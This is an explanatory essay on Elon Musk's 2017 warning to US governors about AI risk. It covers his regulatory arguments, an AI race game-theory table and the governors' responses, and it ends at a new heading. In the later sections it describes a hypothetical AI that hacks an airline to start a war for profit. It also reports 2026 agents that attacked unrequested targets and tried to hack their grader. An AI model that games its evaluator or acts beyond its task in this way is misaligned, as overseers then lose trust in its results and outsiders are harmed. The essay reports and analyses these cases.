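# Elon Musk's 2017 Warning to US Governors about Artificial Intelligence

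## Why was Elon Musk speaking to governors about AI in 2017?

On 15 July 2017 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told a meeting of US governors in Providence, Rhode Island, that artificial intelligence (AI) was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and that government should regulate it before it did harm. Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada had invited him to talk about energy and transport. According to The Singju Post's transcript, *The Future The World & Technology*, AI came up only when Sandoval passed on someone else's question about whether robots would take everybody's jobs.

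An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed millions of people would not be an existential catastrophe if civilization recovered. People who speak of existential risk from AI usually have in mind a superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Musk told the governors that regulation is normally reactive, meaning that lawmakers write the rules after harm has occurred and the public has demanded action. He said AI was a rare case where regulation had to be proactive, with rules written before the harm occurs.

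In 2017, nobody had built anything close to a superintelligence, and ChatGPT was still more than five years away. Most AI systems did one kind of task, such as recognising images or playing a game. The most famous was AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous decade at the board game Go. According to *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018), even top researchers had assumed that a machine would need another ten years to master the game.

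### What the governors' association can do

The National Governors Association (NGA) is the bipartisan body through which US governors meet, share policy ideas and lobby the federal government. It grew out of a 1908 meeting on conservation between governors and President Theodore Roosevelt, and its members are the governors of 55 states, territories and commonwealths, according to its own *A Governor's Guide to NGA* (2013). The chair alternates between the parties each year.

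The association cannot make law, but its members can adopt formal positions on federal policy, which its lobbyists then take to Congress and federal agencies. Under the rules in the 2013 guide, a position needs a majority in one of the association's committees and then the votes of two thirds of the governors present at the closing session. If a proposal arrives late or lacks a committee's backing, three quarters of those present must vote to suspend the rules and pass it. If those rules still held in 2017, governors who heard an alarming speech on the last afternoon of a meeting could have done very little as a group before the meeting ended.

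The association also did not usually lobby for measures like a new national regulator. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *National Governors' Association* (2006) describes the association's lobbying as an attempt to persuade Congress to protect the states' finances and their power to decide for themselves. Governors have more power in their own states, where they can propose legislation and sign or veto bills. A governor who took Musk's warning seriously could therefore press the federal government to act or try to act in a single state, but Musk's host had not planned the session around either option.

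### The Providence meeting

The National Governors Association held its 109th summer meeting from 13 to 15 July, according to its *NGA 2017 Summer Meeting*. More than 30 governors came. Vice President Mike Pence spoke to them about health care, and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, spoke about his country's partnership with the United States. The association's *NGA Summer Meeting Highlights Innovation, International Collaboration* summarises the other sessions, which covered apprenticeships, flood prevention and cybersecurity, and included a talk by Steve Ballmer, the former head of Microsoft, on understanding government through numbers.

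Each chair picks a subject for the year, known as the chair's initiative. The outgoing chair, Terry McAuliffe of Virginia, had chosen cybersecurity. His initiative produced a guide for state officials, a resource centre, and a compact in which 38 governors pledged to improve their states' defences. Sandoval, a Republican, took over from McAuliffe, a Democrat, in Providence, where a drone delivered the gavel.

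Sandoval called his own initiative "Ahead of the Curve: Innovation Governors", and he launched it at the closing session on the Saturday afternoon, with Musk as the attraction. The National Governors Association's *Nevada Governor Brian Sandoval Announces Elon Musk To Appear* gave the subject of the session as emerging technologies and their effects on energy and transport. The announcement does not mention AI, and the nearest it comes is a remark by Sandoval about cars that drive themselves. His plans for the year ran from drones to driverless cars to alternative energy, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada Gov. Sandoval, Tesla's Musk talk high tech*. (What the initiative went on to produce about AI belongs to the later history of the states.)

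The association was hopeful about technology when Musk came to ask governors to fear AI and regulate it right away. In *States Solving Problems*, a LEADERS interview from that summer, the association's executive director, Scott Pattison, praised younger, entrepreneurial governors who did not see new technology as something scary that they had to regulate immediately.

Musk also suited a bipartisan audience. He had sat on President Trump's business advisory councils despite considerable public protest, and had left them in June 2017 when Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris climate accord. Rindels's *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future* reports that when an audience member in Providence asked about this, Musk said he had used the meetings to argue for sustainability and a humane immigration policy, and that staying on would have implied that the accord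 did not matter. Years later, in NBC News' *Elon Musk's first foray into high-level politics looked very different*, Pattison recalled that the association would never have hosted Musk if it had not thought him nonpartisan.

### Tesla's business with the states

Sandoval and Musk already knew each other through a 2014 deal to build Tesla's battery factory, the Gigafactory, east of Reno. That September, Sandoval signed a $1.3 billion package of tax breaks and other incentives to bring the factory to Nevada. Fortune's *Nevada Gov. Sandoval signs off on $1.3 billion tax break for Tesla* (2014) reported that Tesla would pay no sales tax for 20 years, saving about $725 million, and would save more than $300 million in payroll and other taxes through 2024. Lawmakers cut tax credits for insurers and film-makers to free up roughly another $195 million. In return, Nevada expected a $5 billion factory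 with 6,500 jobs. Texas, Arizona, New Mexico and California had also competed for the factory. Both chambers of Nevada's legislature passed the bills unanimously.

On stage in Providence, Sandoval gave Musk the chance to answer critics of the deal. Musk said the press had made it sound as if Nevada were writing Tesla a cheque. He argued that the incentives were spread over 20 years and came to a little over 1% of the roughly $100 billion the factory would have to generate in that time, and that some other states had offered slightly more. He added that Tesla expected to build at least two or three more such factories in the United States within several years, which gave governors who wanted one a reason to listen to him.

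Musk also wanted something from the governors, because some states banned the way Tesla sells cars. Tesla sells online and through its own showrooms, while other makers sell through independent franchised dealers. Louisiana and four other states banned manufacturers from selling directly to the public, according to Fox Business' *Tesla says new law will prohibit direct sales in Louisiana*. In June 2017 Louisiana's governor, the Democrat John Bel Edwards, signed a bill that tightened his state's ban. The bill was originally meant to help police forces buy armoured vehicles, and a Republican legislator, Tanner Magee, added the passage on car sales. The exceptions left in the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 107* (2017) mostly concern existing dealerships that already have a licence and a franchise, so they are of little use to Tesla, which does not franchise. Tesla blamed "special interests",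 by which it meant the state's car dealers. Magee replied that everybody should play by the same rules.

About a month later, Musk and Edwards met privately in Providence. Edwards told the Associated Press that Tesla had asked for the meeting, but his deputy chief of staff told Karlin that the governor had sought it (*Edwards meets with Elon Musk to craft deal for Tesla sales*). Edwards wanted Musk to come to Louisiana to work out a compromise with the dealers. Musk also met privately with Gina Raimondo of Rhode Island, who was hosting the conference, and Dannel Malloy of Connecticut. Representatives of both governors confirmed to the Associated Press that direct sales had come up.

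Musk did not mention the dealership laws in public. He gave governors only general advice, which was to get the incentives right and to review old regulations and remove those that no longer made sense. Axios' *Elon Musk* (2017) noted that all of his businesses, including his new tunnelling venture, the Boring Company, depended on new approaches to regulation.

These interests explain well enough why Musk came to Providence, but they explain much less about why he warned the governors about AI. Tesla needed states to loosen their rules, and arguing for a new regulator was not an obvious way to get that. Musk had also been giving the same warning for three years to audiences with no say over car dealerships.

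### Musk and AI before Providence

Musk's interest in AI seems to date from 2012, when he met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), Musk explained that he was building rockets so that human consciousness could survive a disaster on Earth, and Hassabis suggested that he add AI to his list of possible disasters. Musk thought about it for almost a minute, then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. In 2013 he argued about this danger with Google co-founder Larry Page, who thought that machines more intelligent than people would simply be the next stage of evolution and accused Musk of bias in favour of his own species. Musk tried and failed to stop Google from buying DeepMind, and Google announced the purchase in January 2014.

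Musk began warning publicly about AI in 2014. In August he recommended Nick Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*, on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford. In October Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon", and compared AI developers to the man in the stories who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water.

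Musk's 2014 comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" made headlines, including CBS News' *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is like "summoning the demon"*, but his surrounding remarks are more relevant to his 2017 warning. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes him as saying that if he had to guess, AI was probably the biggest existential threat, and that he was "increasingly inclined" to favour some regulatory oversight. The piece was published by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk whose advisory board Musk had joined. He also said in 2014 that oversight should perhaps be national and international, but did not mention the states. By 2017, he was asserting that AI was the biggest existential threat, no longer presenting it as a guess.

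Musk also spent money on the problem. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Massachusetts think tank focused on existential risks from AI and other technologies. The same year he founded OpenAI with the software entrepreneur Sam Altman and others, as a non-profit laboratory meant to counter Google's dominance and build superintelligence with safeguards. According to Lopatto and Robertson (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, he gave OpenAI $38 million in total, far less than the $1 billion he had once said he would commit, and made his last quarterly payment of $5 million in May 2017, two months before he spoke in Providence.

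Musk was himself developing AI when he warned the governors, and had been for some time. In November 2014, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook invited him to dinner with some of the company's AI researchers, who tried to talk him out of his fears about AI but did not persuade him. A few weeks later, Metz reports, Musk phoned one of those researchers, Yann LeCun, to ask for the names of people who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. This could be seen as hypocrisy, or Musk may have thought that AI was coming anyway and that he had better be involved.

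In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered leading AI researchers, along with Bostrom and Musk, at Asilomar on the Californian coast. Musk sat on a panel of nine who were asked whether superintelligence was possible. The other eight said yes, while Musk jokingly said no, drawing laughter from an audience that knew his views. He later said that the world was heading toward "either superintelligence or civilization ending". He proposed connecting brains directly to machines, and within months he unveiled Neuralink, a company to build such a connection.

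By his own account, Musk had also already raised the matter with President Obama. According to Isaacson, the two met one-to-one in May 2015, and Musk explained the risk and suggested regulation. Musk concluded that Obama understood but was not going to do anything about it. In 2023, Musk wrote that this was his only one-to-one meeting with Obama as president and that he used it to press for AI regulation instead of promoting his companies, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'*.

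When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him whether anyone else had ever said that the meeting with Obama was about AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk had made the claim years before the trial, telling the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2018 that he had warned Obama directly, as TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018) reported at the time. But all of these accounts of what he and Obama discussed come from Musk. We don't have to rely on his word for what he told the governors, because the session in Providence was streamed live on the internet.

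## What did Musk say about AI, and does the argument hold together?

When Sandoval asked about robots and jobs, Musk said that he had seen the most advanced AI and that people should be really concerned about it. He said he kept "sounding the alarm bell", but that people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street. He then called for regulation, talked about jobs and the race between companies to build AI, and returned to jobs. He said that robots would do everything better than people, "bar nothing", and that he was not sure what to do about it. He said transport, which he put at about 12% of jobs, would be among the first kinds of work to go. Sandoval then changed the subject to Tesla's new car, the Model 3, and AI came up again only when other governors asked about it.

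The Singju Post's transcript of the session has some errors, such as giving Nevada's $1.3 billion of incentives for Tesla as $13 billion. On AI it agrees closely with a second transcript, e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, and with most of what reporters quoted, but a few differences affect the meaning. In both transcripts Musk says he has "exposure to" cutting-edge AI. Morris's *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (2017) quotes him as having "access to" it, which sounds more like inside knowledge. WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017), a National Public Radio report, says that Musk called AI "the scariest problem" because of what he had seen of it. In the transcripts, he uses the phrase just after admitting that he does not know what to do about robots outperforming everyone, so he may have meant a world without work for people rather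 than extinction.

### The case for acting before the harm

Musk's argument for regulating AI early went roughly like this:

1. He has seen the most advanced AI, and it worries him.
2. Regulation normally follows disaster. Bad things happen, the public protests, companies resist, and after many years a government sets up an agency.
3. Cars, aircraft, drugs and food harmed some people while this went on, but they did not harm society as a whole.
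4. AI could destroy civilization.
5. So a government that waits for an AI disaster before it regulates will act too late.

Musk gave no example of regulation following disaster, but one is easy to find. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Musk did mention the FAA, but to say that even extreme libertarians would not want to abolish it and trust aircraft makers not to cut corners in a quarter when profits were down.

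He was also right that cars, aircraft, drugs and food had not endangered society as a whole. His list left out nuclear weapons, which he had compared to AI in 2014, and climate change, which he discussed later in the same session. He told Governor Dennis Daugaard of South Dakota that the price of gasoline did not include the "probability weighted harm" of changing the atmosphere and oceans, the size of the possible damage multiplied by its likelihood. The same calculation would have been useful for AI, but Musk did not give the governors a probability of catastrophe or a date.

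Musk's most important claim was that AI could destroy civilization, and he mostly asserted it without giving evidence. He had invested in DeepMind and co-founded OpenAI, so he had better sources than most people. But the governors could not check what he had seen, and the achievements he described to them were already public.

He mentioned two such achievements when Governor John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked how leaders should address the risk. One was AlphaGo's success at Go. Musk said people had thought a computer would never beat the best human player, or wouldn't for 20 years, and then AlphaGo "absolutely crushed" the world's best player. The experts Metz described had expected to wait ten years, not 20, but AlphaGo did surprise them. It beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 and Ke Jie, by then the top-ranked player, three games to none in May 2017. Musk added that it could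 now beat the top 50 players simultaneously. AlphaGo never played such a match, though it won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals around New Year 2017.

Musk's other example was that robots could learn to walk from nothing within hours, "way faster than any biological being". The best-known demonstrations in 2017 used simulated bodies, which can practise much faster than a physical robot. A newborn foal can usually walk within a couple of hours, although evolution has largely prepared it to do so.

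These examples show that AI was progressing quickly, but not that it was dangerous, since a program that can only play Go is no threat to anyone. They do give some support to acting early, because experts who were wrong by a decade about Go might be just as wrong about dangerous abilities.

Even if AI could destroy civilization, smaller accidents might come first, and governments could learn from them as they learned from air crashes. In 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) ranked the episode among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it hurt no one and did minimal economic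 damage, but it helped convince him that AI companies must slow down.

This is good news for reactive regulation only if governments have time to react. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Musk said regulators normally take many years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes much the same complaint about political institutions, and points out that in only four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If he is right about the speed, governments could get a clear warning and still act too late.

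Governments can also regulate too early. Amodei thinks it made little sense to propose a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This objection applies even more strongly to a pause in 2017. It is weaker against the agency Musk went on to propose, whose first job would have been to find out what AI companies were doing.

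### Why companies would not slow down by themselves

Musk also argued that competition keeps companies from being careful. If your competitor is racing to build AI and you aren't, he said, "they will crush you", and your shareholders will ask why you are not going faster. He concluded that a regulator has to make all the companies pause until it is convinced that they can safely continue.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In this example with made-up numbers, firms A and B each choose whether to pause or race. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff and then B's.

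| A's choice | B's choice | No penalty | Penalty of 2 on any firm that races | Penalty of 2 on A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Pause | Race | 0, 4 | 0, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Race | Pause | 4, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Race | Race | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Suppose there is no penalty. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by pausing. A promise to pause would not help much, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

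If a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any firm that races, a firm that races while the other pauses gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by pausing. If both race, each gets −1, which is less than the 0 it would get by pausing. Each firm now does better by pausing whatever the other does, so both pause and get 3, and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect, because without a penalty a firm gains at most 1 by racing instead of pausing.

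But this fails if B is outside the regulator's reach, perhaps in another country. B still does better by racing, so it races. A gets −1 if it races too and 0 if it pauses, so it pauses. The regulator has stopped A, but B now has the lead and is still racing to build the dangerous technology. A governor who regulated only the AI firms based in one state would have the same problem with firms elsewhere.

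Musk supported the race argument with imagined complaints from shareholders, but OpenAI, which he had helped found as a counterweight to Google, was a better example. It had no shareholders pressing it to compete, so fear of a rival can apparently be enough to start another competitor.

By September 2026 some company leaders were making Musk's argument too. Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and that some of the coordination needed to slow AI down would be legally difficult without government support. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI also supported a slower pace, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. The example above assumes that both firms prefer a joint pause to a race. A firm that already thinks AI is safe enough may not prefer the pause, and would see the penalty only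 as a burden.

Competition can also make firms more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when new recruits told other companies they had chosen Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. If care attracts good staff or customers, a firm gains more from pausing than the table shows. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying this about his own company, though he also wants legislation and does not think competition alone will solve the problem.

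Musk liked races in other industries. Later in the session he praised NASA for having SpaceX and Boeing compete to carry astronauts, because each team wanted to be first. But he said NASA should pay only when companies reached concrete milestones, and that "PowerPoint presentations do not count". This fits his request for an AI regulator fairly well, since he wanted companies to compete under enforced rules.

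The most serious problem for the race argument is that the regulator cannot reach foreign rivals, which in American debates usually means China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, r1, that according to Lawfare matched recent American reasoning models and set off calls for the US government to ensure that America won the race. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. Musk told the governors that regulation would not make American firms move to China, but he did not address competitors that were already there.

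There are two main replies to this worry about China. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules affect the race so little that it is unclear which side they help. If so, the table exaggerates the danger, because it includes only racing and stopping, when real rules might only slow firms slightly. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that removing safeguards for fear of a rival does not make a country secure, and that the national security problems of AI call for stronger regulation. These replies work well for light rules, such as testing and reporting, but less well for Musk's proposal that regulators make everyone pause, since a firm could lose its lead if a foreign rival did not pause too.

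### The share portfolio that starts a war

Musk told Hickenlooper that the most dangerous thing was "a deep intelligence in the network" rather than a robot, and that this is hard to grasp because it is not physical. He said such an AI could start a war with fake news, fake press releases and emails that appeared to come from someone else.

He then gave an example based on the Malaysia Airlines plane that a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, though he stressed that he did not think AI had caused this. In his example, someone tells an AI to maximise the value of a share portfolio. The AI buys shares in defence companies and bets against consumer companies, so a war would make both trades profitable. To start one, it hacks into an airline's routing server, routes a passenger plane over a conflict zone, and sends an anonymous tip that an enemy aircraft is overhead. NBC News quotes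 the example more clearly than the Singju Post's transcript, which garbles the AI's goal.

GeekWire, a technology news site, described the portfolio as already heavy on defence shares. In Musk's version, the AI picks the shares and then makes the bet pay off, so the owner need not have any interest in war. That makes the example more useful, because nobody involved wants a war and the AI does not hate anyone. Its only goal is to raise the value of some shares, so it gives no weight to the people on the plane.

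People also do harmful things when somebody rewards them for the wrong result. Musk gave a good example in the same session when he criticised NASA's cost-plus contracts, which pay a company its costs plus a percentage. He said that because a bigger bill means a bigger profit, good people end up working to maximise costs. Musk's imaginary AI is much more capable than a contractor and has only its goal, without the conscience or the threat of prison that can restrain a person.

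Musk did not say how an AI built to trade shares would learn to hack an airline, why it would find a war easier to arrange than an ordinary profitable trade, why its owners would fail to notice, or why a simple rule against breaking the law would not stop it. A human criminal could carry out the same plan, so Musk needed a further reason to think that AI makes it more likely. A war between Russia and its neighbours would be terrible, but it would not normally be an existential catastrophe. It would end civilization only if it became a nuclear war, or if people could not stop the AI afterwards.

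Some of the behaviour in Musk's example no longer seems far-fetched. According to Amodei, the agents in the 2026 incident tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance, and they attacked targets unrelated to their task. This resembles the trading AI in Musk's example, which also attacks outsiders to improve its score, but it does not show that an AI could manipulate countries into a war.

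### Regulations that never die

Before AI came up, Musk advised the governors to review their old rules, because "regulations are immortal" unless someone repeals them. He gave the example of state laws from the early days of the car that required someone to walk a hundred paces ahead of an automobile with a lantern.

A few minutes later, he asked for new regulation of AI. The lantern laws are an awkward example for him because they were proactive regulation. Lawmakers were frightened of a new machine and restricted it before they knew much about its effects. If Musk is right that regulations are almost never repealed, a foolish AI rule written in 2017 would do harm for a long time.

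The two views are compatible. Unnecessary AI regulation loses some innovation, and a later government can repeal it with enough effort, but nobody can reverse the end of civilization. That is a good reason to accept a few bad rules, but only if the danger is likely enough, and Musk had given no probability. The argument is also no help in deciding which rules a governor should write, and a useless rule reduces innovation just as much as a useful one.

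Musk could have reduced the tension by suggesting that AI rules expire after some years unless lawmakers renew them, but he did not. Instead, he suggested that government learn about AI before writing rules for it. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) reports that he was still recommending this in August 2017. An agency that studies AI first is less likely to produce something like the lantern laws, although agencies are also hard to get rid of.

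### How good were his forecasts?

Musk's forecasts about cars at the session provide a small test of his judgement about technology. He guessed that in ten years, by July 2027, more than half of new vehicles made in the United States would be electric, with China probably further ahead, and that almost all new cars would drive themselves. In 20 years, he said, new cars would not have a steering wheel, and driving yourself would be like owning a horse.

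Musk was right that China would lead. In 2024 nearly half of the new cars sold in China were electric, counting plug-in hybrids, while about 8% of new cars sold in the United States were fully electric. The American figure would have to rise about sixfold by mid-2027 to match his guess, and the federal tax credit for buyers ended in September 2025. Musk had sensibly told Daugaard that incentives would determine how quickly vehicles became electric, but his guess was still much too high.

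His forecast that almost every new car would be autonomous by about mid-2027 has done worse. NBC News wrote in 2025 that it was "not close to materializing", and as of December 2026, about seven months remain.

Musk was more careful about the cars already on the road. He said that a car lasts 15 to 20 years, so new production replaces at most about a fifteenth of the fleet each year. Even if every new car were electric or autonomous, it would take another five to ten years for such cars to make up most of the fleet. This estimate is about right, because replacing half the fleet would take seven and a half years at a fifteenth a year, or ten years at a twentieth.

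He also made a forecast about his own factory, which he knew far more about than anyone in the audience. According to Rindels, he said that Tesla had started making the Model 3 the week before and planned to make 5,000 a week by the end of 2017. He warned that people expect production to grow in a straight line, but that it starts very slowly and then grows exponentially. To go from 5 cars a week to 5,000, output has to double about ten times, and Tesla had 24 weeks to do it. Tesla made only 2,425 Model 3s in the last quarter of 2017, and first made 5,000 in a week at the end of June 2018.

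So Musk tended to be right about the direction of change and too optimistic about its speed. Self-driving is the most relevant of these cases because it depends on AI, and he expected that AI much sooner than it arrived. If he made the same mistake about more powerful systems, the governors had more time than he thought. But a prediction that is off by six months, or even ten years, can still come true, and by 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were worrying about how little time was left.

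## What did the governors ask, and how did Musk answer?

After asking about the Model 3, Sandoval invited the other governors to ask questions, and seven did. Musk had already told them that AI threatened civilization, but the first five asked about other things.

Phil Scott of Vermont asked whether cars might one day charge from solar panels on their roofs. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Musk said he had pushed his team on this, but a car has too little surface area and is often parked indoors. He said panels that unfolded over a whole parking space might add 20 to 30 miles a day but would be very expensive. Doug Burgum of North Dakota asked about hackers, and Daugaard asked whether cheap gasoline would hurt electric cars. Matt Bevin of Kentucky asked whether Musk felt pressure from other people's expectations, since the usual market measures did not seem to justify Tesla's value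 of $54 billion. Musk agreed that the share price was higher than Tesla deserved and advised against starting a car company. Asa Hutchinson of Arkansas said that NASA seemed to be floundering, and Musk replied that it needed to put "people in the picture" to win public support.

AI did not become the main subject of the session, and the National Governors Association's summary of the meeting mentions only a question-and-answer session with Musk, not AI. The governors' questions don't show that they dismissed his warning, though, because Sandoval had advertised a session on energy and transport, and some governors had probably come with a question ready.

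Musk's answer to Burgum is relevant to AI, although neither man made the connection. He said that one of the biggest risks with self-driving cars was that somebody might hack a whole fleet, and that a prankster could send every Tesla in the country to Rhode Island. His remedy was a button in each car that software could not override, which would give the passenger control and cut the car's link to the servers. Tesla also encrypted the powertrain and the brakes separately, so that an intruder who reached one would not control the other. A government could easily require such a button in all self-driving cars. Musk proposed nothing as definite when two governors asked him about AI in general, perhaps because it is much harder to see how a button would work for "a deep intelligence in the network".

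### Hickenlooper asks what leaders should do

John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a Democrat, brought the session back to AI. He had written down Musk's remark about an existential risk and read it out to check its accuracy. Musk confirmed that he considered AI "the biggest risk that we face as a civilization". Hickenlooper then asked what Musk would advise a group of leaders to do about such a large and important issue.

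Musk said he wanted regulation because government has to protect the public from danger. He said the first task was to learn as much as possible about AI and look closely at its progress. He then talked about AlphaGo, walking robots and a hypothetical AI that starts a war to raise the value of a share portfolio. The advice to learn about AI was reasonable, but Hickenlooper could not have done much with it in Colorado, because Musk did not say who should do the learning, what they should try to find out, or how they would get the information from companies.

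Hickenlooper was impressed all the same. In an interview the following Tuesday, which appears in NPR's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, he said he had thought about this warning more than anything else he heard that weekend. He recalled that "you could have heard a pin drop", that nobody knew what to say, and that he felt he was in the presence of Alexander Graham Bell or Thomas Edison.

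Hickenlooper may have exaggerated a little. According to e-Discovery Team's transcript, the crowd laughed when Musk admitted he didn't know what to do about robots outperforming everyone. The governor who spoke right after Hickenlooper also knew what to say. But Hickenlooper could have been thinking of the moments after the story about the war, near the end of the session.

In the interview, Hickenlooper worried that a powerful AI could shut down whole parts of a city by turning off the electricity or water, neither of which Musk had mentioned. Hickenlooper seems to have got the idea from cybersecurity, which governors had discussed at the opening session. The idea gave them something they could work on, because states oversee many electricity and water companies, and better defences are useful whether the attacker is an AI or a person. The 38 governors who had just signed the cybersecurity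 compact had already promised to improve such defences, and Musk could have told them that this was a good start.

Hickenlooper also gave his own reason for regulating early. Once an industry exists, he said, "everyone's got a self-interest", and a new rule takes something away from somebody who already has it. Musk's case for acting early relied on the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, but Hickenlooper's reason also applies to ordinary harms, because a company has less reason to fight a ban on a practice it has not yet made money from.

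But rules also benefit some people, who will then fight to keep them. Louisiana's car dealers benefited from the state's ban on direct sales, and Tesla was finding the ban hard to overturn. So an early rule on AI might be easier to pass than a late one but no easier to correct.

Hickenlooper suggested that several governors from both parties work together on possible solutions, as he was trying to do with health care. He pointed out that states often have to put solutions into practice. His proposal was more specific than anything Musk had asked of the governors. Such a group could at least have learned about AI, as Musk recommended, but it would have had little power over AI companies unless California joined, because Google, Facebook and OpenAI were all based there.

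### Ducey's explosive gas

Doug Ducey of Arizona, a Republican, was the last governor to speak. He told Musk that he had spent much of his time in office trying to reduce and eliminate regulations, and that he was surprised by the suggestion to regulate "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". If somebody came up with an explosive gas that had no colour, smell or taste, he said, people would say that the government had to ban it, "and then we'd have no natural gas". Ducey said that Musk had given examples of how AI could be an existential threat, but that he himself still did not understand what type of regulation policymakers should adopt beyond "slow down". He added that policymakers do not typically get in front of entrepreneurs.

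The comparison is a good one, because a list of a technology's dangers can make a ban look obvious when people have not yet seen the benefits. But the history of natural gas only partly supports Ducey's point. In 1937, odorless gas leaked beneath a school in New London, Texas, and the explosion killed about 300 people, most of them children. Texas soon required gas companies to add a strong-smelling chemical.

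Ducey could say that this cheap rule was far better than a ban, and Musk could reply that the state could have written it before the explosion, because people already knew the gas was explosive and odorless. The rule also suggests an answer to Ducey's question, since a government that does not want to ban or slow a technology can still require companies to make its dangers easier to detect. But Texas could learn from New London because the explosion destroyed only one school, and Musk's main point was that an AI disaster might leave no one able to learn from it.

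Without addressing the comparison, Musk replied that the government "does not even have insight" into AI and should begin by getting some. The Singju Post's transcript has him asking for "a standard regulatory agency", which is probably a mishearing. *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?* (Hagemann, 2017) quotes the same answer as "standing up an agency", meaning setting one up. The agency would first find out what AI companies were doing, and the government would then make rules to ensure public safety. Musk expected most AI companies, though not his own, to "squawk" that this would stifle innovation. He ended by saying that once people were aware, they would be extremely afraid, "as they should be".

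### Did Musk answer the question?

Musk answered about half of Ducey's question. Ducey objected to regulating AI before understanding it, and the agency Musk proposed would study AI before writing any rules, so they disagreed less on this point than they seemed to. But Ducey also asked what the rules would be, and Musk gave only their purpose, "to ensure public safety."

Musk was sure that anyone who looked closely at AI would be extremely afraid, and he did not tell the governors what should happen if officials looked closely and were not afraid. He could fairly have said that nobody can list the rules until the agency has done its work, but that argument would have been less convincing because he had also announced what the agency would find.

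Musk was wrong to suggest that the federal government had no insight into AI. Hagemann, writing for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the Obama White House had published a report on the future of AI in 2016, based on hundreds of comments from companies, researchers and others. The report recommended that government keep up with developments but did not call for bans or for companies to seek approval. It also called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed humans' broad intelligence within 20 years.

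However, a single report is a poor substitute for officials who can see what companies are building from year to year. The White House's 20-year forecast runs until 2036, but it looks much less reliable now that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies. A permanent agency could have revised the forecast over time. Hagemann's forecast has not done well either. He thought that alarm about AI was close to its peak and would fade, as it had with early cars and the internet, but in 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were asking for a slower pace.

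The agency was also a smaller request than the pause Musk had described to Sandoval earlier in the session. An agency that only gathers information needs people who understand AI and perhaps a legal power to demand documents. A regulator that orders a pause has to decide which projects to stop, what a company must prove before it can restart, and how to handle a company that refuses. Musk explained none of this, and he did not mention the pause again when Ducey asked for something beyond "slow down".

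He may have thought of them as two stages, with the agency learning first and ordering a pause later if it found good reason to. This fits his answer to Ducey but fits poorly with his argument about the race between companies. Companies that only had to report on their work would still gain by racing, so the race would go on while the agency learned. Musk had also complained that governments take many years to set up a regulator.

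By August, Musk was publicly asking only for government insight into AI. On Tesla's earnings call on 2 August, Korosec reports, he said that government should have at least insight into anything that is a risk to the public, and that "insight is different from oversight". He said he was not advocating a halt to AI development and called such descriptions of his view a "straw man". He had never asked for a permanent halt, but he had gone well beyond insight by asking for a pause that would last until regulators decided to end it.

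### Which government?

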